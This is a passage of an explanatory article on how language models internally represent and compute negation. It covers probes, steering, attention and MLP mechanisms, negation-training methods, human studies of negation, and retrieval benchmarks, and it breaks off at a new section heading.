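# How language models internally represent negation and prohibited behaviours

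## What it means for a model to represent "not" and "must not"

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. The text it takes in often contains denials ("the tumour is not malignant") and prohibitions ("do not mention the price"), and developers also train models out of behaviours they dislike. Researchers who study negation in language models look inside the network in these cases to find out whether the numbers computed for a denied statement differ from those for the affirmed one, by how much, and whether the difference affects what the model writes. This work is part of interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations as well as its outputs.

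### Inside the network

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through several layers, typically a few dozen. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In a model with seven or eight billion parameters, an activation has about 4,000 numbers, so it is a point, or vector, in a space with that many dimensions.

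Each layer has two blocks. The attention block lets the activation at one token draw on the activations at earlier tokens (later ones are out of reach), and this is how a "not" can affect the words that follow it. The MLP block, short for multi-layer perceptron, works on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, associate MLP blocks with transforming features and retrieving facts. Neither block overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, from which all later layers read. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the residual stream after layer ℓ is

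h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (attention output of layer k + MLP output of layer k), summed over k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 is the token's starting list. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can ask what each block put into it. After the last layer the model converts the activation at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine what comes next.

A base model has been pretrained on a large body of text but not yet trained as an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually by having it imitate example dialogues and then optimising it for preferred answers or for rewards.

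### Denying, forbidding and training away

Discussions of "negation in AI" often run together three operations that have little in common mechanically.

Negation changes what a sentence claims. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", which the model completes with one word. They point out that "not" can attach to any concept, so the word alone gives no hint about the answer, and the model has to combine it with "amphibian". The model needs the concept of an amphibian to work out what to exclude, so negation doesn't require that concept to vanish from the activations.

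A prohibition such as "do not mention amphibians" restricts what the model writes next rather than denying a claim about the world. It has to stay in effect for every token the model goes on to produce. If the concept of amphibians stays active after the model has processed the instruction, it might leak into the output.

Developers can train away a behaviour without using the word "not". They penalise certain outputs, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it computes activations. This could change the model's response to every prompt, whereas a denial or a ban in a prompt changes only the activations for that prompt, not the weights.

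The operations interact, since an assistant follows a "do not" instruction partly because of its post-training. But a result about one is weak evidence about another. For example, finding that "the door is open" and "the door is not open" have similar activations would not show that a model trained to be honest is close to a dishonest one.

### Measuring and reading activations

The simplest way to compare two activations a and b is by their cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|). It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

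Raw cosines between activations are high because activations tend to sit together in a region far from the origin, which gives any two of them a large shared component. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gives figures for GPT-2, an older small model. At its last layer, the average activation over the vocabulary has length 379, while a typical token's own average lies only about 0.3 times that distance from this centre. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports that in Pythia-160m, another small model, subtracting the overall mean reduced the mean cosine between the centres of activation clusters from 0.362 to 0.002. Averaging activations over all the tokens of a text also distorts cosines. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) shows that the cosine between such averages rises with the length of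 the texts, regardless of their content. A cosine of 0.9 between two sentences therefore means little without the value that the same procedure gives for unrelated sentences.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes an activation h and computes w·h + b, with w and b fitted on labelled examples. If it classifies new examples correctly, the property is present in the activations in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A sufficiently flexible probe can also succeed by exploiting noise, so Barez and colleagues recommend training the same kind of probe on random labels as a control and measuring its accuracy. Failure is harder to interpret than success because the information may be present but not linearly decodable, a distinction made in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Nonlinear probes, for example, have recovered sentence structure more accurately than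 comparable linear ones.

Probes and several other tools rest on the idea that a property varies along a direction, meaning a vector in activation space. One cheap way to find a candidate is to average the activations for texts with the property, average those for texts without it, and subtract:

d = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it).

Applying the difference-of-means method to negated sentences and their affirmative twins gives a negation direction. Applying it to requests that a model declines and requests it answers gives one version of a refusal direction. The method is simpler than logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, and it avoids a problem that comes from fitting the boundary that best separates the examples. Logistic regression will tilt its direction to cancel out another feature that overlaps with the one of interest. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and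 Tegmark, 2023) found that difference-of-means directions classified true and false statements about as well as the alternatives and had more causal effect on the model's outputs.

The logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the conversion that normally follows the last layer, giving the tokens the model would rank highest if computation stopped there. It is quick and often suggestive. But it relies on middle layers storing information in the format the output step uses, which they may not do, and it doesn't show what later layers do with those tokens.

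A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild a language model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it most. The decomposition is approximate, and features can split, duplicate or change between training runs. Even when a label is plausible, the model may not use the feature the way the label suggests.

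### Intervening on the computation

Everything so far is observation. Steering is an intervention: add a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model is running,

h′ = h + a·d,

and see how the output changes. A reliable change is evidence that something along d has causal influence. It does not explain the mechanism, because one push can disturb several features at once, and a direction that works on one kind of prompt may fail on another.

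Activation patching replaces an activation with one recorded under different conditions. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt ending with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, for the model to label true or false. They copied in activations from a run of the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one token position and one layer at a time, and recorded how far each swap moved the model towards "TRUE". The swaps that mattered were at the city's name, around the full stop that ends the statement, and at the final position, where the model produces its answer. The effect around the full stop suggests that the model forms an assessment there of whether the whole statement is true. Patching provides about the most direct causal evidence available, but a null result is ambiguous because the model may carry the same information along a second route.

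### Present, usable and used

Much disagreement about negation stems from different meanings of "represent". Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels in *Use and usability*. An internal state may carry information about something, carry it in a form that other parts of the system could use, or carry information that those parts actually use. A successful linear probe supports the first two, but only intervention can provide evidence of actual use. Some philosophers also require that a representation be capable of being wrong. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts this requirement from earlier work. Under it, a state represents "not" only if setting it artificially can make the model treat an affirmed sentence as denied.

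A language model can encode information without using it in its answers, and negation is one of the clearest examples. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Linear probes on the activations at the end of the prompt separated true statements from false ones essentially perfectly in all six models, so the probe results did not show how much the models' own answers differed. Laubrock scored those answers with d′, a measure of discrimination that is 0 at chance and had a maximum of 4.54 in this test. Two models reached the maximum, while OLMo 2 7B scored 0.80 and Apertus 1.5 8B scored −0.88, meaning that it tended to rate false statements as truer than true ones.

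Even when a probe's direction influences a model's behaviour, most of what the probe picks up may have little effect on that behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down the direction of a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into sparse autoencoder features, using prompts that told the model to answer deceptively. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to each. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent.

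Activations can also influence a model's output when probes can barely read the relevant information from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports such activations in the middle layers of image models that count objects. It also reports final-layer activations that no longer affect the answer, although probes can easily read the count from them.

In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found directions in three models, across five concepts, that detect a concept well but work backwards as a control. Texts showing the concept score high along such a direction, yet adding the direction makes the model express the concept less. This is a particular problem for research on opposites, where it is easy to assume that a direction pointing towards X also pushes the model towards X.

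### Three meanings of "near neighbour"

People sometimes say that a thing and its negation are close together inside a model. This could mean that their activations have a high cosine similarity, that a probe can still detect the denied or forbidden concept, or that steering, a change of prompt or a little more training can easily turn one into the other. These are separate claims, and a small invented example shows that one can be true while another is false.

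In a simple example, a vector c of length 10 represents the content of a statement, such as "the door is open", and a perpendicular vector p of length 2 represents polarity, meaning whether the statement affirms or denies that content. The activation is c + p for the affirmed statement and c − p for the denied one. These activations have a dot product of |c|² − |p|² = 100 − 4 = 96, and each has squared length 100 + 4 = 104, so their cosine similarity is 96/104, or about 0.92.

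The two are nearly the same by that measure, but a probe that measures only the component along p gets +2 for the affirmed statement and −2 for the denied one, so it separates them perfectly. If c had length 100, the cosine would rise above 0.999 and the probe would do just as well, because its accuracy depends on how much activations scatter along p, not on how large their other components are. A high cosine therefore does not show that a model fails to distinguish the two.

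The cosine also depends on the choice of origin, so the same two activations can look nearly identical or exactly opposite. Adding a shared offset of length 20, at right angles to c and p, to both activations makes their cosine 496/504, or about 0.98. Subtracting the pair's midpoint instead leaves p and −p, whose cosine is −1.

A probe along c reads 10 in both cases, so the content remains fully recoverable after the denial. A model can therefore handle the negation in "the door is not open" correctly even though "open" is detectable in its activations. Likewise, detecting amphibians with a probe after an instruction to avoid them does not show that the model is about to mention one.

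Adding −2p moves c + p exactly onto c − p, a step of length 4 for an activation of length about 10. Whether the output changes depends on the later layers. If p has no effect on them, the output stays the same, and Torop and colleagues' inverted directions show that the step may even have the opposite of the expected effect. Distance alone cannot explain how easily a model is steered, because the distance is the same both ways, while *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier findings that models frequently move more easily one way along a dimension than the other.

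The effects of further training are even harder to infer from this example, because it holds the weights fixed, while training changes them and the c and p they produce. So only training experiments can test the claim that training a model towards a trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out.

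## How a model computes the word "not"

When a model completes "The Colosseum is in the country of", different parts of the network add to the scores of different candidate words. "Colosseum" raises the scores of words related to Italy, "country" raises the scores of country names, and both raise the score of "Italy". Negation can't work by addition alone, because the model has to combine "not" with the concept it negates.

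Zhou and colleagues compare two explanations of how a model could complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" correctly. Under the suppression hypothesis, the model raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians, without needing to represent "not an amphibian". Under the construction hypothesis, it first computes an activation that represents "not an amphibian", and this activation, together with "animal", raises the scores of mammals and other alternatives.

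Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, found suppression in another task, where prompts have several right answers, such as a request to list the cities of a country. They found that models promote all the answers, including those already on the list, and then suppress the ones already given. Attention to the earlier answers starts the suppression, and MLP blocks amplify it. A negated concept resembles an answer already given, since both appear in the prompt and should stay out of the output. The initial case for construction was weaker. It rested on an earlier suggestion that MLP blocks work more by promoting tokens than by demoting them, and on studies of human readers, which support it less than Zhou and colleagues' citation implies.

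### The route from "not" to "dog"

Zhou and colleagues made 648 negated prompts by putting each of 162 questions into four templates. Each prompt had an affirmative version and a pair of one-word answers, such as "frog" for the affirmative prompt and "dog" for the negated one. The researchers tested six base models with about seven billion parameters each. They read the models' scores for the token immediately after the prompt, so the models could not reason in writing before answering.

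The right answer outscored the wrong one 92 to 97 per cent of the time on affirmative prompts, but only 45 to 58 per cent of the time on negated ones. Some of the errors were blatant, such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird."

Yet the models did respond to "not". Suppose "frog" leads "dog" by 5 points on the affirmative prompt and by 1 point on the negated one. The answer to the negated prompt is still wrong, but the gap has moved in the right direction. Zhou and colleagues define sensitivity as the share of prompt pairs in which the gap moves this way. It was between 95 and 98 per cent in all six models.

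The training history of one model, OLMo 2, suggests that accuracy near 50 per cent on negated prompts is not due to guessing. Its accuracy fell steeply early in pretraining and then partly recovered, whereas a model that guessed would have stayed near 50 per cent throughout. This pattern fits a model that learned a bias towards the affirmative answer early and later learned to handle negation well enough to partly overcome it.

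To find the source of this bias, they disabled attention in the later layers. An attention block has several heads, each of which moves information between tokens in its own pattern. Their method, Attention Sink, lets a token attend only to itself and to the marker at the start of the text, which carries no useful information. This is a milder restriction than it sounds, because 64 to 80 per cent of the final prompt token's attention already goes to these two places. With attention disabled from layer 17 of 32 onwards, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent. Mistral-7B's rose from 45.2 to 65.9 per cent, and the other four models ended between 64 and 69 per cent.

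Attention in the late layers was therefore promoting answers like "frog". Zhou and colleagues call the heads responsible "shortcut heads" because they follow the association between "amphibian" and "frog" regardless of the "not". The researchers chose the best starting layer for each model on the same prompts they used for scoring, which somewhat overstates the gain. About a third of negated prompts still got wrong answers, so the shortcuts cannot be the whole explanation.

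They then traced the successful computation in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It begins at the word "amphibian". By layer 4, a linear classifier could detect from the activation there whether the prompt contained "not", with close to perfect accuracy. This test is easy because the two versions of each prompt differ only in whether they contain "not" or a word like "indeed". The result shows that information about "not" has reached "amphibian", but it doesn't show that the model has combined the two.

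In the middle layers, attention then carries the result to the end of the prompt. Zhou and colleagues ran the negated prompt but replaced the attention outputs at its final token, a few layers at a time, with those from the affirmative run. In a separate test, they used Attention Sink to disable attention a few layers at a time. Both tests pointed to the layers around 14 in Llama, where disabling attention sharply reduced accuracy. Disabling it around layer 17 improved accuracy, so attention there undermines the negation that attention carried forward only a few layers earlier. Disabling it in much later layers made little difference.

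To see what the middle layers carry, Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to the attention outputs. When Y was "gas", the outputs promoted "solid". For "in Asia" they promoted "America", and for "located near the ocean" they promoted "inland". Construction predicts this, since none of the promoted words appears in the prompt. The researchers then took the ten most promoted tokens at each of layers 10 to 18 and had another language model judge whether any related to "not Y". More than 80 per cent of prompts had at least one such token. On more than 30 per cent of prompts, the tokens that attention pushed down most included words related to Y, such as "Europeans" for "Europe".

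They conclude that models use both mechanisms and that construction plays the larger part. The two percentages support that ranking only weakly, and individual cases like "solid" are more persuasive. A prompt counted towards a percentage if just one token out of ninety qualified, and the judging instructions allowed opposites, incompatible categories and anything that strongly implies "not Y" through general knowledge. One of their worked examples accepts "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable". Far more words fit "not Europe" than fit "Europe", so the count probably favours construction.

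In the last step, MLP blocks in roughly layers 17 to 25 turn the negated concept into answers. For example, on a prompt asking for operating systems that are not open source, a sparse autoencoder feature at layer 21 promoted "Windows" and ".exe". The evidence for this step is weaker than for the rest of the account. Zhou and colleagues inspected about 50 features for each of 20 prompts and found 13 interpretable features that promoted the answer, from only 8 of the prompts.

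### Repeating the answer

Zhou and colleagues use prompts that name the concept to avoid. But the question "What is not the capital of Spain?" leaves out the word to avoid, "Madrid", so the model has to retrieve it before it can rule it out.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built 105,048 examples of this kind from six benchmarks of factual questions, logical reasoning and questions about images. They paired each ordinary question with versions containing "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". When a model answered the ordinary question correctly, they measured how often it gave the same answer to the negated one.

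| Model | Ordinary questions answered correctly (%) | Same answer repeated under negation (%) | Changed answers of the right kind (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6 | 60.9 | 94.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9 | 52.6 | 96.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8 | 37.4 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2 | 47.1 | 96.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 71.1 | 87.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4 | 54.0 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 52.0 | 95.5 |
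| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 39.7 | 95.3 |

All the open models here are post-trained versions, and the last two rows are commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Llama and OLMo take only text, so their averages exclude the two image benchmarks. The last column shows that when a model changed its answer, the new answer was nearly always the right kind of thing, such as another city, even when it was not an especially sensible choice.

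These rates are startling for commercial models, but they need careful interpretation. Yoon and colleagues do not state whether the eight models could write out reasoning before answering. For the open models, they specify only greedy decoding, which means always choosing the highest-scoring token. A model that first wrote "the capital of Spain is Madrid, so I need another city" might do far better. The questions are also unusual. Hardly anyone asks "What is never the capital of India?", and a model trained to be helpful might treat it as a mistake. Yoon and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the tested models, to judge the answers, but this seems to have introduced little error, since its judgements matched those of human annotators 96 per cent of the time.

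Two patterns in the errors may help explain them. The models repeated an answer more often when they had given it a high probability on the ordinary question, although the strength of this relationship varied between models. They also favoured certain answers to negated questions, a tendency Yoon and colleagues call negation bias. For example, a model that tends to answer "Paris" whenever a question excludes a capital will tend to be wrong when the excluded capital is Paris. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark, models changed their answer less often when the right answer to the ordinary question was also one they favoured for negated questions.

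### Inside Gemma 3

To explain these patterns, Yoon and colleagues analysed four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. They began with cases where the model successfully switched to another answer. Negation shifts the model's preference from the original answer towards the new one, and they measured most effects as a percentage of that shift. An intervention that scores 100 per cent undoes the negation completely.

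As in Llama, information from "not" reaches the final token mostly indirectly. Swapping the information that attention moves from "not" to the words that set the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", had an effect of 15.1 per cent in layers 8 to 11. Swapping what those words pass to the final token had an effect of 21.9 per cent in layers 22 to 25. The direct path from "not" to the final token had an effect of only 1.3 per cent.

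Negation changes the activations at the final token in much the same way whatever the question. Yoon and colleagues used the paired prompts to compute a negation direction, which they call the negation signal. At layer 22, the differences in activations between the two prompts in each pair had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 with this signal. Taking differences removes most of the shared component that inflates raw cosine similarities, but inserting almost any extra word might still shift activations in a common way.

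Removing the direction is a better test. When they subtracted it at the final token around layer 25, Gemma 3 12B went back to the original answer in up to 48.6 per cent of cases. Subtracting it at layer 24 left Llama 3.1's rate of original answers at about 20 per cent and raised Qwen3.5's only from 1 to 12 per cent. Removing it at earlier layers had somewhat more effect on both models, but the evidence that a single direction carries "not" is stronger for Gemma.

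The signal doesn't specify the new answer, so later components have to produce one. Yoon and colleagues identify three changes. Some attention heads retrieve less of the original answer. Head 13 in layer 31, for instance, directs 36.3 per cent of its attention to words like "Spain" on ordinary prompts, but 8.6 per cent on negated ones. Other heads attend more to words like "the capital of" and promote the whole category of possible answers. Finally, certain MLP neurons (single units within an MLP block) promote specific answers within that category.

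To test these roles, they reset components to their values from the ordinary prompt. Resetting five heads undid 21.4 per cent of the negation's effect, against 2.1 per cent for random heads. Resetting 256 neurons undid 24.7 per cent, against 0.1 per cent for random neurons, and resetting both sets undid 35.2 per cent. These components clearly matter, but much of the effect must come from elsewhere. Restoring what the head in layer 31 takes from words like "Spain" undid only 0.8 per cent, so that head does very little by itself.

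Suppression and promotion are also less clearly separated than the description suggests. The change that negation causes in the 256 neurons supposedly promotes the new answer, but when the researchers doubled it, the main effect was to suppress the original answer. The original answer's log-probability fell by 8.26, a nearly 4,000-fold drop in probability. The new answer's log-probability also fell, by 1.06.

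Within a category such as cities, negation pushed activations in a similar direction even when the original answers differed, and that direction favoured the model's most common negated answer as the replacement. Negation mostly makes the original answer less likely and this common answer more likely, without reliably ensuring that the two are different. If the model used the original answer, such as "Madrid", to work out what to exclude, the push should depend on that answer.

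### Why confident answers survive

This mechanism can fail because the push is too small or because it points towards the answer the question excludes. In failed cases the components still responded to "not", but less strongly. The head in layer 31 reduced its attention to the answer words from 38.1 to 17.2 per cent, compared with a fall to 8.6 per cent in successful cases. Yoon and colleagues tried to correct 606 failures in which Gemma 3 12B had repeated its answer. When they removed what five heads took from the answer words, the model still repeated its answer in 94.9 per cent of them. Doubling the neuron changes reduced this to 58.6 per cent, and doing both reduced it to 57.6 per cent.

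A natural explanation is that the correction has a fixed size, so it can reverse a narrow lead but not a wide one. If "Madrid" starts far ahead of "Paris", the same correction leaves it in front. The causal evidence for this is incomplete. Yoon and colleagues measured how much the selected heads supported the original answer on ordinary prompts, and did not find more support in the failures. The difference was inconclusive in three models, and in Gemma 3 4B the failures had less support. Confidence in the original answer predicts repetition, but apparently not because these heads retrieve that answer more strongly.

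They nonetheless used the idea to design a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), which demands a larger correction when the original answer is more confident. It takes the scores, or logits, that the untrained model gives to each possible first token of the answer, and extends the change that "not" already causes:

target = s(ordinary) + β · [s(negated) − s(ordinary)], with β ≥ 1.

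At β = 1, the target is the model's existing response to the negated prompt. ALiT uses the smallest β, up to 20, at which some other token outscores the original answer by as much as the original answer outscored the second-ranked token on the ordinary prompt.

In an invented example, "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" scores 6 on the ordinary prompt. Adding "not" changes the scores to 8 and 7, so Madrid still wins. Madrid's original lead was 4 points, and each unit of β moves the gap 3 points towards Paris, so Paris needs β = 8/3 to win by 4. If Madrid had started at 12 and "not" had changed both scores by the same amounts, Paris would have to win by 6, which requires β = 4. ALiT trains the model to reproduce the target scores on negated prompts while penalising any change to its answers on ordinary ones.

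Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 prompt pairs from PopQA, one of the factual benchmarks, and tested it on held-out PopQA questions and the other five benchmarks. They compared ALiT with three standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to give an answer borrowed from another question of the same type. Unlikelihood training lowered the probability of the original answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) taught the model to rank the borrowed answer above the original.

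| Training | Answer changed, PopQA (%) | Right kind of answer, PopQA (%) | Answer diversity, PopQA (%) | Answer changed, other benchmarks (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 99.7 | 90.9 | 46.9 | 78.0 |
| ALiT | 96.6 | 99.9 | 86.5 | 85.0 | 77.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8 | 100.0 | 8.0 | 86.5 | 77.0 |
| Unlikelihood | 100.0 | 54.0 | 75.2 | 89.4 | 78.0 |
| DPO | 100.0 | 42.8 | 73.6 | 99.2 | 77.4 |

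Diversity here is the share of answers in a category other than the most common one. After supervised fine-tuning, the score was 8 per cent, so the model gave one stock answer about 92 per cent of the time. Unlikelihood training and DPO stopped the repetition but often produced answers that weren't cities. ALiT avoided both problems, with a negligible loss on general benchmarks.

Supervised fine-tuning also worsened the bias when the original answer was the model's favourite, reducing the rate of changed answers from 34.2 to 18.8 per cent, while ALiT raised it to 40.2 per cent. For other answers, ALiT reached 67.1 per cent. These figures are hard to reconcile with ALiT's overall rates of 85 and 96.6 per cent, since no weighted average of 40.2 and 67.1 can be that high. The direction of the comparison is probably more reliable than its size. ALiT's success shows that a confidence-dependent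 target works well in one model, which is only indirect evidence for the explanation of failure that inspired ALiT.

### Weak correction or competing shortcut?

In both accounts, "not" first changes the activations at other words in the prompt, and the middle layers then carry that change from those words to the final token. Both teams studied Llama 3.1 8B and identified nearly the same layers. Zhou and colleagues found the crucial attention around layer 14 in the base model, and Yoon and colleagues found that removing the negation signal had its largest effect at layer 13 in the post-trained model.

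*How Language Models Compute Negation* (2026), a workshop study of factual prompts in Gemma 3 and Qwen3, found the same sequence. The model first combines the negation with information about the relation, and the result reaches the final position in the middle-to-late layers. In later layers, the model moves away from the original answer, partly by attending less to the subject. The study is therefore evidence against the simple account that the model computes the affirmative answer and a late switch flips it. It supports Yoon and colleagues' version in particular, though both studies rely heavily on Gemma 3.

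Evidence from GPT-2 Small is much weaker. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) used 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences to trace the effect of negation to a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6 of the model's 12. Their score is the log-probability of a word after the affirmative text minus its log-probability after the negated text, and they count a positive score as a failure. But if the word is the affirmative answer, a positive score means that "not" made it less likely, as it should. Their failure rates, which reach 100 per cent for sentences about capitals, are therefore difficult to interpret. On a separate set of 360 natural sentence pairs, disabling the heads changed the average score only from 0.762 to 0.755, and in the opposite direction from the change on the original pairs. The results give modest support to the idea that middle-layer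 attention matters.

All of these experiments use explicit negators, mostly "not" and similar words. In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, Tariq, Cong and colleagues tested a wider range of negators in Gemma-2-27B, using made-up words so that the model could not rely on associations like the one between "amphibian" and "frog". They found a small set of sparse autoencoder features at layer 10 that responded to "no", "never", "fail" and the prefix "un-", and they could reverse the model's logical conclusion by intervening on these features. This suggests that at least one larger model computes something more general than the presence of the word "not". GPT-2 Small performed almost at random on their logical tasks, which is another reason not to rely too much on results from that model.

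The accounts differ over what the model promotes in place of the negated concept. In Zhou and colleagues' examples, it depends on Y, so "not gas" leads to "solid". In Yoon and colleagues' examples, it depends mainly on the category, so questions that exclude a capital tend to lead to the same capital, whichever one they exclude. Differences between the prompts may explain much of this. "Gas" appears in the text and has obvious alternatives, whereas the model has to retrieve "Madrid", which has no opposite. A network could plausibly construct "not gas" and still promote its usual capital for "not Madrid". An instruction not to mention Madrid differs from both cases because it doesn't call for a replacement. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by running both analyses on the same prompts.

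They also explain the failures differently. Zhou and colleagues think a separate shortcut overrides a correct computation, while Yoon and colleagues think the computation itself is too weak. These could be two descriptions of the same heads, since a head that keeps retrieving "frog" from "amphibian" despite the "not" can be seen as either a shortcut or a case of insufficient suppression. Disabling all attention from layer 17 onwards fixed a substantial number of Zhou and colleagues' errors, whereas removing what five heads retrieved fixed only about 5 per cent of Yoon and colleagues'. But the first intervention is far larger, so the difference in results is weak evidence that the failures have different causes.

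### Negation in human readers

Yoon and colleagues contrast their mechanism with how people process negation. They cite accounts in which people first retrieve the affirmed meaning and then use it to work out what to exclude, whereas they say a model only suppresses that meaning. Psychologists still disagree about whether people do this.

*Can We Prepare to Negate?* (Dudschig and Kaup, 2020) describes the main models of how people process negation. Under the two-step model, a reader of "the door is not open" first imagines an open door, then a closed one. Under the fusion model, the reader imagines the closed door straight away, because "not open" leaves only one possibility. Even under the fusion model, a reader of "the dress was not red" may have to imagine a red dress first, because the actual colour is unknown. Dudschig and Kaup had 20 people press a left or right key in response to phrases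 such as "now left" and "not left". Negation increased the average response time from 525 to 645 milliseconds, and extra time between "not" and "left" did not reduce this delay. That fits the two-step model better, because people cannot start by imagining "left" until they have read it.

Other evidence suggests that processing negation involves no additional step. *Brain Inhibitory Mechanisms Are Involved in the Processing of Sentential Negation* (2019) cites a finding that the brain produces the same electrical response to the false statements "Zebras are not stripy" and "Ladybirds are stripy". *Mental simulation of the factual and the illusory in negation processing* (2024) describes the question as still vigorously debated.

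*Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues, 2024) is the study most directly relevant to suppression and construction. In it, 78 people moved a cursor along a scale, for instance from "bad" to "good", while reading short phrases. When they read "not good", they first moved towards "good", then turned towards "bad" from about 700 milliseconds after the adjective appeared, but they never moved as far towards "bad" as they did when they read "bad" itself.

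In a second experiment, Zuanazzi and colleagues recorded the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. A classifier trained to distinguish adjectives like "good" and "bad" in affirmative phrases also worked on negated ones. If negation had turned "not good" into "bad", the classifier would have confused the two adjectives systematically, labelling "good" as "bad" and "bad" as "good". Briefly, soon after the adjective appeared, "good" and "bad" were harder to tell apart in negated phrases, so negation seems to weaken the original meaning rather than replace it. Zuanazzi and colleagues describe this as a possible suppression mechanism, although Zhou and colleagues cite the study in support of construction.

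The parallel is tentative. Coopmans, Mai and Martin (2024), in *"Not" in the brain and behavior*, point out that the method suits adjectives with undisputed opposites and that nouns, verbs and whole sentences remain to be studied. They also note that "good" could produce similar brain responses in both kinds of phrase because it is the same word. Still, weakening the original meaning is close to what Yoon and colleagues observed in Gemma 3. If people and models do differ, the difference is whether they then use the original meaning to choose an alternative. An experiment with "good" and "bad" cannot test this because the alternative is already on the scale.

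## How close negated and affirmed statements lie

Early evidence that models treat "X" and "not X" as nearly the same came from BERT, a 2018 Google model trained to fill in masked words. Kassner and Schütze (2020) found that BERT often predicted the same word with and without "not". *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025) recounts an example in which BERT gave "dog" for both "A beagle is a type of" and "A beagle is not a type of". Ettinger (2020) reported similar insensitivity when BERT had to supply category words.

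Identical answers don't imply identical activations, so later work measured the similarity directly, mostly in models built to compare texts.

### Sentence embeddings and search

An embedding model turns a text into one vector, so software can compare texts by cosine similarity. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested nine of these models on the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", a paraphrase of it, and its negation. In eight models, the negation was closer to the headline than the paraphrase was, and in the ninth the two were equally close. Cosine similarity to the headline ranged from 0.93 to 0.97 for the negation and from 0.82 to 0.95 for the paraphrase.

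Some of these models give even unrelated sentences a cosine similarity above 0.6. As a baseline, Cao used sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. When the two sentences were unrelated (rated below 0.2), the first was closer to its own negation than to its partner 99 per cent of the time. With partners rated 0.6 to 0.8, the negation was closer 52 per cent of the time, and with near-paraphrases the partner was usually closer. In embedding models, a sentence is therefore about as close to its negation as to a sentence that people judge to mean roughly the same thing.

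A long sentence can be closer to its negation than to a version with a minor change in wording. For a sentence about grant funding, *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.98 between the original and its negation, and 0.96 between the original and a version with "very well" inserted after "may".

Whether this is a defect depends on the use. Someone searching for evidence on polar bears and obesity probably wants both headlines, but someone who asks which drugs are not safe in pregnancy needs the search engine to distinguish "not safe" from "safe".

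*NevIR* (2023) is a benchmark for this second kind of search. Each item has two documents that differ only in a negation, and two queries, one for each document. A model passes an item only if it ranks the correct document first for both queries, so random ranking scores 25 per cent. A model that ignores negation scores zero, because it puts the same document first both times.

*Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the benchmark and added newer models. The embedding models from the original study scored between 6.5 and 11.1 per cent. Among the newer ones, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large reached 22.6 per cent and GritLM-7B reached 39.0. Cross-encoders, which read the query and the document together, scored between 25 and 65 per cent. Generative models given both documents and asked to rank them ranged from 11.4 per cent for a small Qwen model to 77.3 for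 OpenAI's o3-mini, compared with 100 for people.

These models are old, so the differences between types matter more than the absolute scores. Three of the systems are based on the same generative model, Mistral 7B. A version converted into an embedding model scored 19.7 per cent. GritLM, which was trained both to embed and to generate text, scored 39.0 per cent, and the ordinary chat version scored 46.3 per cent when prompted to rank. The three also differ in training data, but the comparison suggests that much of the problem arises when a model has to compress a text into one vector for matching.

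### "No dog" retrieves dogs

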